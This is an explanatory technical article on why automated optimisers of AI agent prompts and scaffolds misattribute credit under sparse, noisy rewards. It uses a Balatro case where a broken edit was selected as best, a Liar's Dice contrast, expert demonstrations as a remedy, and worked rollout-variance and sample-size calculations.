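# Credit assignment failures in automated optimisation of prompts and agent scaffolds under sparse, noisy rewards

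## How prompts and agent scaffolds are optimised automatically

Automated scaffold optimisation improves an AI agent without retraining its language model. A program rewrites the agent's prompts and the code around the model, runs the new version on a set of tasks, and keeps it if it scores better than the old one. Engineers mostly do this work by hand. They read the logs of failed runs, guess at a cause, change a prompt or a tool, and try again. *Understanding the Challenges in Iterative Generative Optimization with LLMs* (Nie, Daull and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey in which only 9% of agent systems used any automated design, even counting simple prompt tuning. Researchers have built optimisers that run the whole cycle unattended, but these are weak at identifying which changes helped.

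### Agents, scaffolds and rollouts

An agent is a language model that repeatedly calls a tool, reads the result and picks the next step until it stops. The model on its own only turns text into text. The scaffold is the prompts, tools, memory and control code around the fixed model. *ReCreate* (Hao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) divides it into four editable parts: the model's role, the procedure it follows, the tools it can use, and the way it stores and retrieves information. Many papers call the scaffold a harness. Both terms are used loosely, and Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026) grew out of a public question about what they mean.

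Anthropic's engineering guide to evaluating agents uses the example of an agent that books flights. The scaffold for such an agent might contain an instruction to check dates, a flight-search tool, a payment tool, and code that trims old messages when the conversation gets long. A rollout is one complete attempt at one request. The agent may end a rollout by announcing that the flight is booked, but the attempt succeeds only if a reservation exists in the database.

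That check gives a sparse reward, meaning one score at the end and little or no information about the steps in between. The reward, $r_t$ in the notation of *Harnessing Uncertainty* (2025), is zero at every step except the last. Booking a trip is also a modest long-horizon task, one where success depends on a long chain of steps and an early mistake may surface only at the end. An agent that misreads the month at step 3 can spend twenty more steps booking the wrong flight without making another mistake, and it gets the same zero as it would for a declined card.

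Serious agent tasks are much longer than this. Zhang's (2026) survey of reinforcement learning for language models, *From Reasoning to Agentic*, puts typical agent rollouts at 10 to more than 100 turns and 100,000 to 500,000 tokens (word fragments) or more. In one set-up on SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software bugs, agents averaged about 64 turns. Because a language model samples its words at random, the same agent can also succeed at a request on one run and fail at it on the next with nothing changed.

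### The optimisation loop

The optimiser is the whole automated loop around such an agent. One pass goes like this:

1. A language model, the proposer, reads the record of earlier attempts: the scaffold code, the scores, and the traces, which are step-by-step logs of what the agent saw and did.
2. The proposer writes a candidate, an edited version of the scaffold. If the traces show bookings in the wrong month, it might add a line telling the model to repeat the date back before paying.
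3. The optimiser runs the candidate on the development set, the tasks whose scores it uses to choose edits.
4. An acceptance rule compares the candidate with the incumbent, the version it would replace. Greedy acceptance, the simplest rule, keeps the candidate whenever its measured score is higher.
5. The candidate's code, score and traces join the record, and the next proposal starts from there.

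*VeRO* (Ursekar, Shanker and colleagues, 2026), a test bed for agents that optimise other agents, describes almost the same loop as the typical case. Its loop can roll back an edit if the score falls, but this step is optional, and edits that leave the score unchanged are kept. When the budget runs out, the loop returns the highest-scoring version.

How much of a trace the proposer should read is an open design choice. Nie and colleagues had a language model rewrite programs that play eight Atari games. Before each edit, the model saw either a single step of play or a longer stretch. The longer stretch worked better in four games, and the single step worked better in the other four.

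Step 3 accounts for most of the cost. Hao and colleagues cite a cost of about $500 for one run of ADAS, an earlier agent-design system, on only 20 sample tasks from a puzzle dataset. Ursekar and colleagues allowed each optimiser in their benchmark eight evaluations per run. Budgets like these leave few rollouts for judging any one edit.

### The objective, and the number the optimiser gets instead

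Lee, Nair and colleagues (2026), in *Meta-Harness*, state the goal formally. Let $M$ be the fixed model, $H$ a scaffold, $x$ a task drawn from a distribution $\mathcal{X}$, $\tau$ a rollout, and $r(\tau, x)$ its reward. The optimiser is looking for

$$H^* = \arg\max_{H} J(H), \qquad J(H) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \mathcal{X},\; \tau \sim p_M(H,x)}\big[\, r(\tau, x) \,\big].$$

The goal is to find the scaffold with the highest average reward over all the tasks the agent might meet and all the ways each rollout might go. *Elicitation or Expansion?* (2026), which analyses where scaffold gains come from, uses the same objective. Ursekar and colleagues add a limit on the number of evaluations and treat the grader as another source of randomness, because it is often a language model.

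Nobody can compute $J(H)$. With $n$ development tasks and $k$ rollouts on each, what the optimiser gets is a small-sample average:

$$\hat{J}(H) = \frac{1}{nk} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \sum_{j=1}^{k} r(\tau_{ij}, x_i).$$

The true effect of an edit that turns $H$ into $H'$ is $J(H') - J(H)$. The acceptance rule uses only the estimate $\hat{J}(H') - \hat{J}(H)$, which is the true effect plus an error that depends on which tasks are in the development set and on random variation in their rollouts. With 20 booking requests and one rollout each, a single lucky booking raises the average by five points. A false acceptance occurs when this error causes the optimiser to keep an edit whose true effect is zero or negative. A held-out set, made of tasks that played no part in choosing edits, gives a fresh estimate for the final version, but during the search the optimiser has only the development score.

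### GEPA, MIPROv2 and Meta-Harness

*GEPA* (Agrawal, Tan and colleagues, 2025) describes a method called reflective prompt evolution, which edits only prompts. Each round takes a candidate from a pool and runs it on a small batch of tasks. A language model then reads the current prompt, the trace, the score and any text the grader produced, such as a compiler error, and rewrites the prompt of one module. GEPA reruns the same batch with the new prompt. If the average score rises, the new candidate enters the pool, and GEPA scores it once on each task in a separate selection set. To choose what to edit next, GEPA takes the candidates that hold the top score on at least one task, drops any that another candidate dominates, and samples from the rest in proportion to how many tasks each one leads. On four benchmarks with the small model Qwen3 8B, this selection rule gave an average gain of 12.4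 points over the starting prompts, against 6.1 for a variant that always edited the best overall candidate. The final output is the candidate with the best average on the selection set. Scoring candidates for selection uses most of GEPA's rollouts.

MIPROv2 writes a fixed pool of candidate instructions, then searches for the best combination of instructions and worked examples. It is the current version of an optimiser introduced in *Optimizing Instructions and Demonstrations for Multi-Stage Language Model Programs* (Opsahl-Ong, Ryan and colleagues, 2024), and it ships with DSPy, an open-source library for building programs out of language-model calls. It first runs training examples through the program and saves the successful ones as worked examples. A language model then writes instructions for each module, using a summary of the data, a summary of the program and a random tip such as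 "be concise". During the search, a Bayesian surrogate, a statistical model that predicts a combination's quality from the scores so far, picks what to try next. By default, each trial uses 35 tasks, and after every five trials MIPROv2 runs the combination with the best average on the full validation set. It outputs the combination that scores best on that set. Opsahl-Ong and colleagues chose this kind of search partly because it copes well with noisy scores, but they acknowledge that it cannot use what it learns to improve the instructions themselves.

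Meta-Harness gives the proposer the most freedom. Lee and colleagues use a coding agent, Claude Code running Anthropic's Opus 4.6 model, to rewrite the scaffold's Python code directly. Every earlier candidate has a folder with its code, scores and raw traces, and the proposer searches these folders with ordinary command-line tools. In one run it opened a median of 82 files per iteration, about 40% of them traces. A typical search tries around 60 scaffolds over 20 iterations. Any candidate that passes an interface check goes into the archive with its score, however low, and the proposer can build on any candidate there.

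The raw traces seem to matter a great deal. On a text-classification task, the median candidate reached 50.0% accuracy on the search tasks when the proposer could read the traces, 34.6% when it had only code and scores, and 34.9% when it had written summaries as well as code and scores. On separate test data, the chosen scaffold scored 48.6%, against 40.9% for the best hand-designed one. For TerminalBench-2, a set of 89 hard command-line tasks, Lee and colleagues used the same tasks for the search and the reported results, arguing that splitting them would have weakened the search signal too much.

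Each of these optimisers picks the candidate with the highest measured score, so the winner's score tends to overstate its true performance.

### Credit for actions and credit for edits

Credit assignment is an old problem in reinforcement learning, the method that trains a model's weights by trial and reward. *A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Pignatelli, Ferret and colleagues, 2023) traces it to Marvin Minsky, who in 1961 described the task of dividing credit for a success among the many decisions that led to it. Late and noisy feedback makes it hard to tell good decisions from good luck. When the flight agent gets its booking, for example, the reward doesn't show whether the date check at step 3 or the choice of search terms at step 9 earned it.

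Reinforcement learning often answers the question crudely. Two common algorithms, REINFORCE and GRPO, give every token in a rollout the same credit, so that, as Zhang points out, one wrong tool call at turn 3 draws the same penalty as dozens of correct actions after it. But there is at least a rule. In its simplest form it is

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha \, A(\tau) \sum_{t} \nabla_{\theta} \log \pi_{\theta}(a_t \mid s_t),$$

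where $\theta$ stands for the model's weights, $\alpha$ is a small step size, $A(\tau)$ is how far the rollout's reward lies above or below that of comparable rollouts, and $\pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$ is the probability the model gave to the action it took. The formula fixes how every weight moves. A lucky rollout pushes the weights slightly the wrong way, and over thousands of rollouts such pushes largely cancel. Agrawal and colleagues gave GRPO 24,000 rollouts per benchmark when they compared it with GEPA.

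When optimising a scaffold rather than model weights, the optimiser has to identify which edit, if any, caused a change in score. No formula can do this, because a successful booking can't be differentiated with respect to a sentence in a prompt or a line of Python. *DemoEvolve* (Che, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a study of scaffold optimisation in video games, draws the same contrast. A failed run might come from missing information, poor priorities, a misused tool or faulty control logic, and the final reward does not distinguish between them, so the proposer has to infer the cause from the traces. Scaffold edits also can't be applied in small steps, so a lucky score can lead the optimiser to adopt a whole edit, whereas a lucky rollout would change model weights only slightly.

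Opsahl-Ong and colleagues considered three ways to address a version of this problem in programs with several prompts. The first is to change one module at a time, which limits false blame but is slow, and a good change may show no benefit until another module improves. The second, used by MIPROv2, is to fit a surrogate model that can estimate each choice's contribution from many trials. The third is to have a language model read the history and infer which choices deserve credit. GEPA and Meta-Harness both depend on this third approach, and GEPA's results support it. Across six benchmarks with Qwen3 8B, GEPA averaged 54.9 against GRPO's 48.9, using less than a third as many rollouts on each benchmark.

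A TerminalBench-2 run of Meta-Harness illustrates this reasoning. The starting scaffold scored 64.4%. The first two candidates each combined a plausible bug fix with a rewritten prompt, and they scored 58.9% and 57.8%. The proposer attributed the drop to the new prompt, which both candidates shared, and tested the fixes without it. The score rose to 63.3%. Lee and colleagues present this as causal reasoning, and the inference is sensible, but each version has only one reported score, so it is hard to say how much of the recovery came from dropping the prompt and how much from chance.

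Che and colleagues distinguish a better score from a functional improvement, which must visibly change what the model sees or how the agent behaves. A better score can also fail to carry over to new games. In their experiments with the card game Balatro, a scaffold evolved from the agent's own rollouts beat the starting scaffold on the development games but not on held-out games. *Code as Agent Harness* (2026) treats automated scaffold editing as already well under way, but still lists causal evidence for why an edit helped as a task for future work.

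When each rollout is long, costly and random, and yields only a single score, a candidate can outscore the incumbent by luck. The acceptance rule then keeps an edit that had no effect or made performance worse. The optimiser records that edit as the cause of the higher score, and the proposer bases its next edit on this mistake.

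## An inactive edit selected as the best: the Balatro case

The clearest documented example of this mistake comes from an experiment with the card game Balatro. Che and colleagues ran an optimiser on an agent that plays the game, then checked whether the new feature in the best-scoring version worked. The feature was meant to show the model a warning, but the warning never appeared in the model's input. An inactive edit like this one changes the source code without changing the model's input or the agent's behaviour.

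### The game and the search

Balatro is a single-player game in which the player scores points by making poker hands. A full game has eight stages of three rounds each. In every round the player must reach a target score with a limited number of hands and discards, and missing the target ends the game. Between rounds the player spends money in a shop, mainly on jokers, special cards that change how later hands score. The last round of each stage is a "boss blind", which adds a handicap such as disabling certain cards. Many jokers are strong only in combination, so a joker bought in round 4 might not raise scores much until round 15, if it ever does.

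BalatroBench, a public benchmark for language models that play Balatro, ranks them by the average round they reach. Che and colleagues used almost the same measure but ignored any play beyond the 24 rounds of a full game. This reward is very sparse because each game yields only one score, while the human experts who recorded winning games for the study made about 342 decisions per game.

Che and colleagues used Meta-Harness as the optimiser. GPT-5.4 played the game at low reasoning effort, and Claude Opus 4.7 proposed the edits at maximum effort. There were five game seeds, which are codes that fix the shuffles and shop stock, with three used for development and two held out. The search ran for 10 iterations with about two candidates in each, and every candidate played one game on each development seed. These roughly 60 rollouts cost about $2.13 each, or $128 in total, excluding the proposer's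 cost. The search selected the candidate with the highest average round, using the share of completed games to break ties. That candidate then played three new games on each of the five seeds, for another $32.

During the search, a candidate's score was the average of three games. If one of those games ran to round 24 instead of ending at round 12, the average rose by four rounds. Che and colleagues defend the small sample as an engineering trade-off, since fixed seeds give every candidate the same three games and more rollouts would make each step slow and expensive. Nine games per candidate instead of three would have cost about $380. But a fixed seed does not make the result repeatable, because the model can make a different purchase early on, which changes the rest of the game.

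### The winning edit and the audit

The edit selected as the best, `face_exposure_shop_hook`, was supposed to warn the agent about The Plant, one of Balatro's boss blinds. The Plant disables all face cards (jacks, queens and kings), which can ruin a player whose deck and jokers depend on them. This is a real danger, and the advice sounds sensible. The new code was meant to detect this dependence while the agent was in the shop and could still buy something else, and then add a warning to the prompt.

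The agent's starting scaffold was BalatroLLM, an open-source program. According to its *Strategies* documentation page, the program builds a new prompt from templates before each decision, filling in the current cards, money and jokers. The proposer had placed its warning in one of these templates, inside a block that would appear only if a particular variable was set. If the variable isn't set, the template omits the block, but the rest of the prompt is complete and valid, so the game continues normally. When the program loads a set of templates, it checks only for missing files and missing descriptive fields, so it would not catch a block that never appears.

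Che and colleagues searched all 517 requests that the agent had sent to the model in three games on the development seeds. They looked for four phrases that occur only in the new text, such as its heading, "Face-Card Exposure Metrics", and found none. They traced the absence to an implementation error that kept the warning from ever triggering. The absence alone would not have shown an error, because the warning is conditional and should not appear in games where the agent doesn't rely on face cards.

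The check needed no new rollouts, because the traces Meta-Harness keeps for the proposer include the full text of the model's inputs. But the loop did not require the proposer to confirm that an edit had taken effect, and the acceptance rule used only the score.

### The gain that survived a rerun

In the final evaluation, the winner averaged 19.33 rounds on the development seeds and completed four of nine games, while the starting scaffold averaged 17.00 rounds and completed three. On the held-out seeds, the winner averaged 16.33 rounds and the starting scaffold averaged 16.83, and each completed two of six games.

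The score of 19.33 comes from nine new games played after the selection, so no lucky game from the search could have inflated it. An engineer who reran the winning edit on the same seeds, with three times as many games as the optimiser had used, would have seen a gain of 2.33 rounds and probably kept the edit. Only the held-out seeds and the audit cast doubt on it.

Che and colleagues attribute the development gain to noisy candidate selection. That explains why the edit won the search, but not its result on the new games, which played no part in the selection. Chance could easily explain that result too. In a separate comparison of two scaffolds with 15 games each, they report a 95% confidence interval about seven rounds wide, which implies a standard error of about 1.8 rounds. With nine games each, the standard error would be about 2.3, so two equally good scaffolds would differ by 2.33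 rounds or more in about a third of such comparisons. The two sets of nine games differ by 21 rounds in total, which is less than the difference made by two games running to the end instead of failing halfway.

The other possibility is that the two versions differed in some other way that did have an effect. The audit proves that the advertised warning was absent, but not that both versions sent the model the same prompts. The proposer may build on any earlier candidate, so the winner could have inherited a working change from one of them. Che and colleagues write of "nearly identical prompts", which leaves room for small differences. If an inherited change did help, it helped on the three development seeds and not on the other two. Comparing the complete prompts from both versions, instead of only searching for four phrases, would narrow this down.

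In either case, the archive now links a high score to a warning about face cards, and a proposer relying on that link could write more warnings about boss blinds.

### Score improvements and functional improvements

The face-card warning brought a better score without the functional improvement that Che and colleagues ask for, since the warning never reached the model.

An edit can reach the model and work as designed but still be useless, as may have happened in a second Balatro search. Che and colleagues gave the proposer a web-search tool so that it could read rules and strategy guides, and kept everything else the same. The resulting agent seemed to play differently. It entered each round with an average of $18.96, against $10.89 for the starting scaffold, counting unreached rounds as zero. Strategy guides recommend saving money in Balatro, but the agent averaged 16.80 rounds across all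 five seeds, against 16.93 for the starting scaffold. Che and colleagues suggest that general advice to save can make the agent too cautious to buy the cards it needs to survive.

### Liar's Dice, where the loop worked

These failures might simply mean that the optimiser was poor. To test the loop where feedback is easier to trace, Che and colleagues also ran it on Liar's Dice, a short bluffing game. Players hide their dice and take turns bidding on how many dice in total show a given face, with each bid beating the last, until someone challenges. The researchers used one version with three dice each and another with five, in which ones are wild and the first challenge ends the match. In both, they tested GPT-5.4 against itself, the small model Qwen-3.5-4B against GPT-5.4, and Qwen against itself.

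Most candidates played on only five development seeds, so this search also used little compute and produced noisy scores. The more careful held-out test used 30 new seeds, each played twice with the players' seats swapped. The average score rose from 0.392 to 0.800 (a win counts as 1, a draw as 0.5 and a loss as 0), and the selected scaffold beat the starting one in all six comparisons.

The edits themselves make it clear why. When Qwen played itself with three dice, the winning scaffold hardly used the model at all. The code estimated the probability that the current bid was true and challenged it if that probability was below 30%. Otherwise it made the smallest legal raise that had at least a 50% chance of being true. GPT-5.4's scaffold for the same game also used the opponent's bids to guess at the hidden dice, and then ranked the options by expected value. If a bid is true with probability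 $p$, a challenge wins with probability $1-p$, so with a win worth 1 and a loss worth −1 its value is

$$2(1-p) - 1.$$

The code gave a raise that was true with probability $q$ the value $2q - 1$ and chose the best option.

A game of Liar's Dice is usually lost on one or two bids, and a proposer reading the trace can find them. The edits also had large effects. Doing the probability arithmetic in code fixes a weakness that comes up in every game, and noise is unlikely to hide or produce a gain of 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1. The experiment shows that the loop can work, but it is weaker evidence about the effect of task length, because Balatro differs from Liar's Dice in other ways too. For example, a few lines of probability code come close to playing Liar's Dice well, which nobody would expect of Balatro.

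Long games with sparse rewards make false acceptances more likely, but they don't seem to rule out progress. Slay the Spire 2, a second long game, is a deck-building game in which the player climbs through numbered floors, choosing routes, fighting monsters and adding cards to a deck. Health and cards carry over between fights, so an early mistake can prove fatal many floors later. The median rollout took 211 model calls and 2.2 million input tokens. Using only the agent's own rollouts, Meta-Harness raised the average floor it reached on held-out seeds from 18.17 to 23.17.

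### Human demonstrations as a remedy

As a remedy, Che and colleagues suggest showing the proposer how a competent player plays. An agent's failed games may show, for example, that it overspent, but they contain no examples of spending well. Written guides recommend saving but don't make clear when to stop. A recorded game shows what an expert did in each situation and how it turned out, so the proposer can work out when advice should apply.

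The experts played the normal versions of both games while a program recorded each situation and action in the same format as the agent's rollouts. Che and colleagues collected nine successful games of each, three per development seed. The Balatro sessions lasted 27 to 38 minutes each, for a total of four to six hours. Players could also type comments, and left 59 in Balatro and 72 in Slay the Spire 2. Only the proposer had access to the recordings, not the model that played the test games.

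The table gives the average round or floor reached in the final evaluation, with the share of successful games in brackets. Success means completing the game in Balatro, or beating the first act's boss, on floor 17, in Slay the Spire 2.

| Scaffold | Balatro, development | Balatro, held-out | Slay the Spire 2, development | Slay the Spire 2, held-out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting scaffold | 17.00 (33%) | 16.83 (33%) | 20.00 (33%) | 18.17 (17%) |
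| Optimised from own rollouts | 19.33 (44%) | 16.33 (33%) | 23.67 (44%) | 23.17 (50%) |
| Own rollouts and web search | 16.67 (22%) | 17.00 (33%) | 27.44 (67%) | 24.83 (50%) |
| Own rollouts and demonstrations | 23.33 (89%) | 20.00 (67%) | 30.33 (89%) | 28.83 (100%) |

The scaffold from the demonstration-guided search did best in every column. Its development scores may be inflated, because the proposer was shown experts winning on those same seeds. The held-out columns are the fairer comparison, with gains of about 3.2 rounds in Balatro and 10.7 floors in Slay the Spire 2.

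Some evidence also suggests that the Balatro agent's behaviour changed. It entered rounds 19 to 23 with an average of $55.37, close to the experts' $61.87 and far above the starting scaffold's $6.61. These averages count games that have already ended as zero, so they depend on both how much an agent saved and how long it survived. Dividing by the share of games that got that far gives a rough average for the games still in progress of about $68 for the new agent, $62 for the experts and $17 for the starting scaffold. The agent therefore seems to have saved more, not just lasted longer. This evidence is less direct than a search of the prompts, but random selection alone would be unlikely to produce it.

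#### Demonstrations without the search

Che and colleagues tested whether the agent needed only the experts' advice, and not the search, by putting the advice straight into the starting scaffold's prompt. The nine Balatro games were about 68 times too long to fit into one model call, so Claude Opus 4.7 summarised them in two ways. In one version, the agent received summaries of all nine games together, each up to 500 words long. In the other, Claude summarised each stage of play, and the agent received only the summary for its current stage.

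Neither version beat the starting scaffold on held-out seeds. In Balatro, the agent averaged 16.17 rounds with game summaries and 16.83 with stage summaries. In Slay the Spire 2, it averaged 18.17 floors with game summaries, the same as with the starting scaffold. With stage summaries, it averaged 14.67 floors and never beat the first boss.

On Balatro's development seeds, however, the model averaged 20.56 rounds with the stage summaries and completed six of nine games. This apparent gain was larger than the inactive edit's, but it also vanished on the held-out seeds. The advice in the summaries did reach the model, and it came from expert games on the same three development seeds. Some of it may have suited only those seeds, even though the instructions for writing the summaries forbade seed-specific answers.

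Che and colleagues conclude that the gains come from turning demonstrations into working parts of the scaffold. That is plausible, but the comparison is a little uneven. The demonstration-guided search covered about 20 candidates and kept the best, whereas each kind of summary was tried once. A search over different summaries would have been a harder test.

#### The permutation tests and their limits

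Che and colleagues used a permutation test to check whether the gains could be due to chance. For each seed, they had three results from the starting scaffold and three from the demonstration-guided one. If the two scaffolds were equally good, the labels on these results would be interchangeable. There are 20 ways to split six results into two labelled groups of three, so five seeds allow $20^5$, or 3.2 million, relabellings. The p-value is the share of these that give a difference at least as large as the observed one.

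The average gain over all five seeds was 5.07 rounds in Balatro (95% confidence interval 1.60 to 8.67, p = 0.023) and 10.47 floors in Slay the Spire 2 (95% confidence interval 6.53 to 14.67, p ≈ 0.00004). Both gains stayed significant after a correction for running two tests, and the average gain was positive on every seed in both games.

These tests pool all five seeds, however, including the three development seeds that the optimiser used to pick the scaffold. By the same rough calculation as before, the Balatro gain on the two held-out seeds alone is little more than one standard error, which chance could easily produce, while the Slay the Spire 2 gain is more than three. Most of the evidence for demonstrations therefore comes from Slay the Spire 2. Two held-out seeds per game is also a very small sample. The tests account for chance variation between rollouts on these seeds, but they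 can't show how the scaffolds would do on others.

Combining the evidence from both games, Che and colleagues also found that the demonstration-guided scaffolds outperformed those optimised from the agent's own rollouts (p = 0.013) and those optimised with web search (p = 0.026). They caution that this does not establish an advantage in each game separately.

They ran each kind of search only once per game, and they acknowledge that their tests do not measure how much the outcome would vary between searches. This matters a good deal for Balatro, where the demonstration-guided scaffold was compared with the winner of a search without demonstrations, and that winner's main feature was broken. A second search without demonstrations might have produced a winner whose main feature worked. The demonstrations also did not make the acceptance rule more reliable. Better proposals may have larger true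 effects, which are easier to distinguish from noise, but the optimiser still chose among about 20 candidates based on three games each. The method also needs people who can already do the task well and an interface that records their actions in the agent's format.

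## Why rollouts of long-horizon agents vary, and how many are needed

Three games per candidate were too few for the Balatro optimiser to tell a working edit from a broken one. The number needed depends on how much an unchanged agent's score varies between rollouts, and on long tasks it can vary widely. In *SaaS-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of professional work in real business software, a Qwen model scored 0.80 on an expense-reimbursement task in its first run and 0.10 in its third. A Gemini model scored 0.10, 0.10 and 0.70 on the same task.

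### Sources of variation

Much of the variation between rollouts comes from how the model generates text. At each step, a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the software that runs it draws one at random according to those probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how often the software draws an unlikely token. At temperature 0 the software always takes the most probable token, so in theory identical inputs give identical rollouts.

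*On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) tested three models in two scaffolds on SWE-bench Verified, a checked set of 500 software bugs. Each model-scaffold pair ran through the set ten times at its recommended temperature and ten times at 0, for a total of 60,000 rollouts. The best and worst of ten runs with the same settings differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, depending on the set-up. Temperature 0 did not reduce the standard deviation between runs in any of the six pairs, and it can lower the success rate. In the simpler scaffold, DeepSWE-preview fixed 31.4% of the bugs at temperature 1.0 and 20.4% at 0.

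The randomness that remains at temperature 0 comes from rounding. A computer rounds after each arithmetic operation, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. The order depends on the hardware and on how many other requests the server is processing. When two tokens have almost equal probabilities, a rounding difference can change which one the model picks.

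The environment also adds randomness. A card game shuffles its deck, and in τ²-bench, a customer-service benchmark, a second language model plays the customer. A fixed seed controls the shuffle but not the customer's wording. Websites sometimes fail to load, and software packages change from week to week.

Faults in the infrastructure that runs the agent also cause variation. *Accelerate Bench* (2026), which tests agents on speeding up programs, needed 768 scored runs for eight of its agents. While collecting them, it lost 215 other runs to failures of the model provider's interface, 108 to cancellations and 18 to runtime errors. The benchmark replaced these runs without scoring them. An optimiser that counted them as zeros would penalise whichever candidate it was testing during an outage.

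Time limits also let smaller faults affect the score. *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* (2026) points out that a slow model server uses up time the agent needs for the task. Removing the time and memory limits on Terminal-Bench 2.0, the command-line tasks that Lee and colleagues used to test Meta-Harness, raised success rates by 5 to 10 points. In *Benchmarks as Software*, Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found that timeouts accounted for more than half of the failed attempts on a repaired version of the benchmark. With GPT-5.4, a longer time limit closed a 20-point gap between scaffolds. An edit that only makes the agent faster can therefore look like one that makes it more capable. Terminal-Bench 4.0 has since given every task an eight-hour limit, which the strongest models rarely reach.

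Graders also make mistakes, though many of these are not random. In *When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable* (2026), a faulty grader altered the state it was checking and raised the recorded success rate from 65.5% to 94.3%. Repeating the rollouts would have reproduced the error. The inflation ranged from 24 to 34 points across agents, which was enough to change the order of the top agents.

Random disagreement by a grader may matter less than one would expect. *AgentLens* (2026), which scores coding agents partly by formal checks and partly by a language-model judge, ran one configuration five times. The formal checks accounted for 60.5% of the variance in the overall score, mainly because the agent finished borderline tasks in some runs and not in others. Of 32 test scenarios, the agent passed 15 every time, failed one every time and had mixed results on the other 16.

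### How one early action changes the rest of a rollout

Fixing the seed does not remove the variation between rollouts, because a seed fixes only how the game responds to each action. In the notation of Che and colleagues, with seed $\rho$, state $s_t$ and action $a_t$,

$$s_{t+1} = F_\rho(s_t, a_t).$$

Two rollouts on the same seed stay in the same state only for as long as the agent takes the same actions in both. A Balatro game might split like this:

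1. Both rollouts reach the first shop with the same money and the same stock. The model words its reasoning slightly differently in each, and it buys a joker in one and saves the money in the other.
2. In the next round the same cards are worth different amounts, because only one player holds the joker. The agent plays different hands and leaves different cards in the deck.
3. The two rollouts reach the second shop with different sums of money. Even if the stock is the same, a card may be affordable in one and out of reach in the other.
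4. By round 12 the decks, jokers and savings have little in common. A boss blind that barely affects one deck ends the game for the other.

After the first purchase, the two games still use the same seed, but few of their decisions match. A proposer that compares their traces will find hundreds of differences, nearly all of which would have appeared without any edit.

Bjarnason and colleagues measured how soon rollouts diverge in coding tasks. Pairs of rollouts typically produced their first different token within the first 1% of the text. For DeepSWE-preview in the simpler scaffold, the median split came at token 5, and temperature 0 delayed it only to token 56. In one example at temperature 0, Qwen3-32B had to change how the web framework Django splits lists into pages. Two rollouts matched for 93 tokens, then one continued "Let me search for the Paginator class" and the other "Let me check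 the Django source code". The rollout that went on to search a single file put new code in the wrong place and failed the task, while the one that searched a whole directory produced a working fix.

Bjarnason and colleagues expect longer tasks to amplify such differences, but they did not compare tasks of different lengths. A pass-or-fail result with success probability $p$ has variance $p(1-p)$, which never exceeds 0.25 however long the task is. Greater length probably increases variance by turning near-certain passes into uncertain ones. Graded scores, such as the round reached in Balatro, can vary more widely.

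### The variance of a measured difference

Suppose an optimiser compares an incumbent and a candidate on $n$ tasks, with $m$ rollouts of each version on each task. Let $p_i$ and $q_i$ be their true success probabilities on task $i$. These probabilities vary across tasks with variances $\sigma_p^2$ and $\sigma_q^2$, because some tasks are harder than others. Rollouts of a single task also vary, by $p_i(1-p_i)$ for the incumbent and $q_i(1-q_i)$ for the candidate. Call the averages of these quantities over all tasks $w_p$ and $w_q$. If each version runs on its own random set of tasks, the measured difference $\hat\Delta$ has variance

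$$\operatorname{Var}(\hat\Delta_{\text{unpaired}}) = \frac{\sigma_p^2 + \sigma_q^2}{n} + \frac{w_p + w_q}{nm}.$$

If both versions run on the same tasks, the variance is

$$\operatorname{Var}(\hat\Delta_{\text{paired}}) = \frac{\sigma_d^2}{n} + \frac{w_p + w_q}{nm}, \qquad \sigma_d^2 = \sigma_p^2 + \sigma_q^2 - 2\operatorname{Cov}(p_i, q_i),$$

where $\sigma_d^2$ is the variance of the edit's effect, $q_i - p_i$, from task to task.

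Pairing removes the variation in difficulty that the two versions share, so an unlucky draw of hard tasks lowers both scores equally. Repeating each task reduces the error from variation between its rollouts, since $m$ divides only $w_p + w_q$. Only adding tasks reduces $\sigma_d^2/n$, the error that comes from testing an edit on tasks where it happens to work unusually well. Pairing does not reduce the variation between rollouts, because two games on the same seed soon diverge. For an inactive edit, $p_i = q_i$ on every task, so $\sigma_d^2$ is zero and all the error in a paired comparison comes from differences between rollouts.

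*On the Fragility of Self-Improving Agents* (Ye, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives a rough idea of how large each part is. It reports three runs of a web agent on each of the 812 tasks in WebArena, which cover shopping, maps and other websites. The agent passed 54.8% of tasks on average. It passed 43.3% in all three runs and 65.4% in at least one, so 22.1% had mixed results. When three runs are mixed, two of the three possible pairs disagree, so two runs of the same task disagree about 14.7% of the time. That rate equals $2w$, which gives $w \approx 0.074$. The total variance of a single result is $0.548 \times 0.452 \approx 0.248$. About 30% of the variance is therefore between runs of the same task, and pairing could remove much of the other 70%, which is between tasks.

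Ravichandran, Tripathi and colleagues (2026), in *AT-AT*, used both methods to test an optimiser that rewrites an agent's tools. They ran the original and edited tools on the same held-out tasks, 30 times each. Scores rose by about 7 points on both the telecom and airline tasks in τ²-bench, but even with 30 runs, only the telecom gain was statistically significant.

### How many rollouts a comparison needs

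The standard calculation uses a significance level of 5% and a power of 80%. At this significance level, a useless edit will appear to make a real difference in one test out of twenty. At this power, a real gain of the chosen size will pass the test four times out of five. The corresponding multipliers from the normal distribution are 1.96 and 0.84, so the true gain $\delta$ must be at least $1.96 + 0.84 = 2.80$ standard errors to meet both requirements.

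With $N$ independent rollouts per version, each on a different task, and success rates near 50%, the standard error is $\sqrt{2 \times 0.25 / N}$. Solving for $N$ gives

$$N = \frac{2.80^2 \times 2 \times 0.25}{\delta^2} \approx \frac{3.92}{\delta^2}.$$

The cost columns use the $2.13 that Che and colleagues paid per game of Balatro.

| True gain | Rollouts per version | Cost per version | Cost of both versions |
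|---|---|---|---|
| 20 points | 98 | $209 | $417 |
| 10 points | 392 | $835 | $1,670 |
| 5 points | about 1,570 | $3,340 | $6,680 |

Detecting a gain half as large costs four times as much, because it takes four times as many rollouts. The Balatro search cost $128 for about 20 candidates, and testing each of them well enough to detect a 5-point gain would have cost about $67,000.

The Balatro search used the average round reached, which carries more information than a pass or a fail. Che and colleagues' confidence interval implies a standard deviation of about five rounds per game. With that much variation, confirming a true gain of 2.33 rounds, the apparent advantage of the inactive edit, would take about 70 games per version, or $150. The real figure is probably higher, because they estimated the interval from only three games per seed for each version, and such small samples tend to understate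 the spread.

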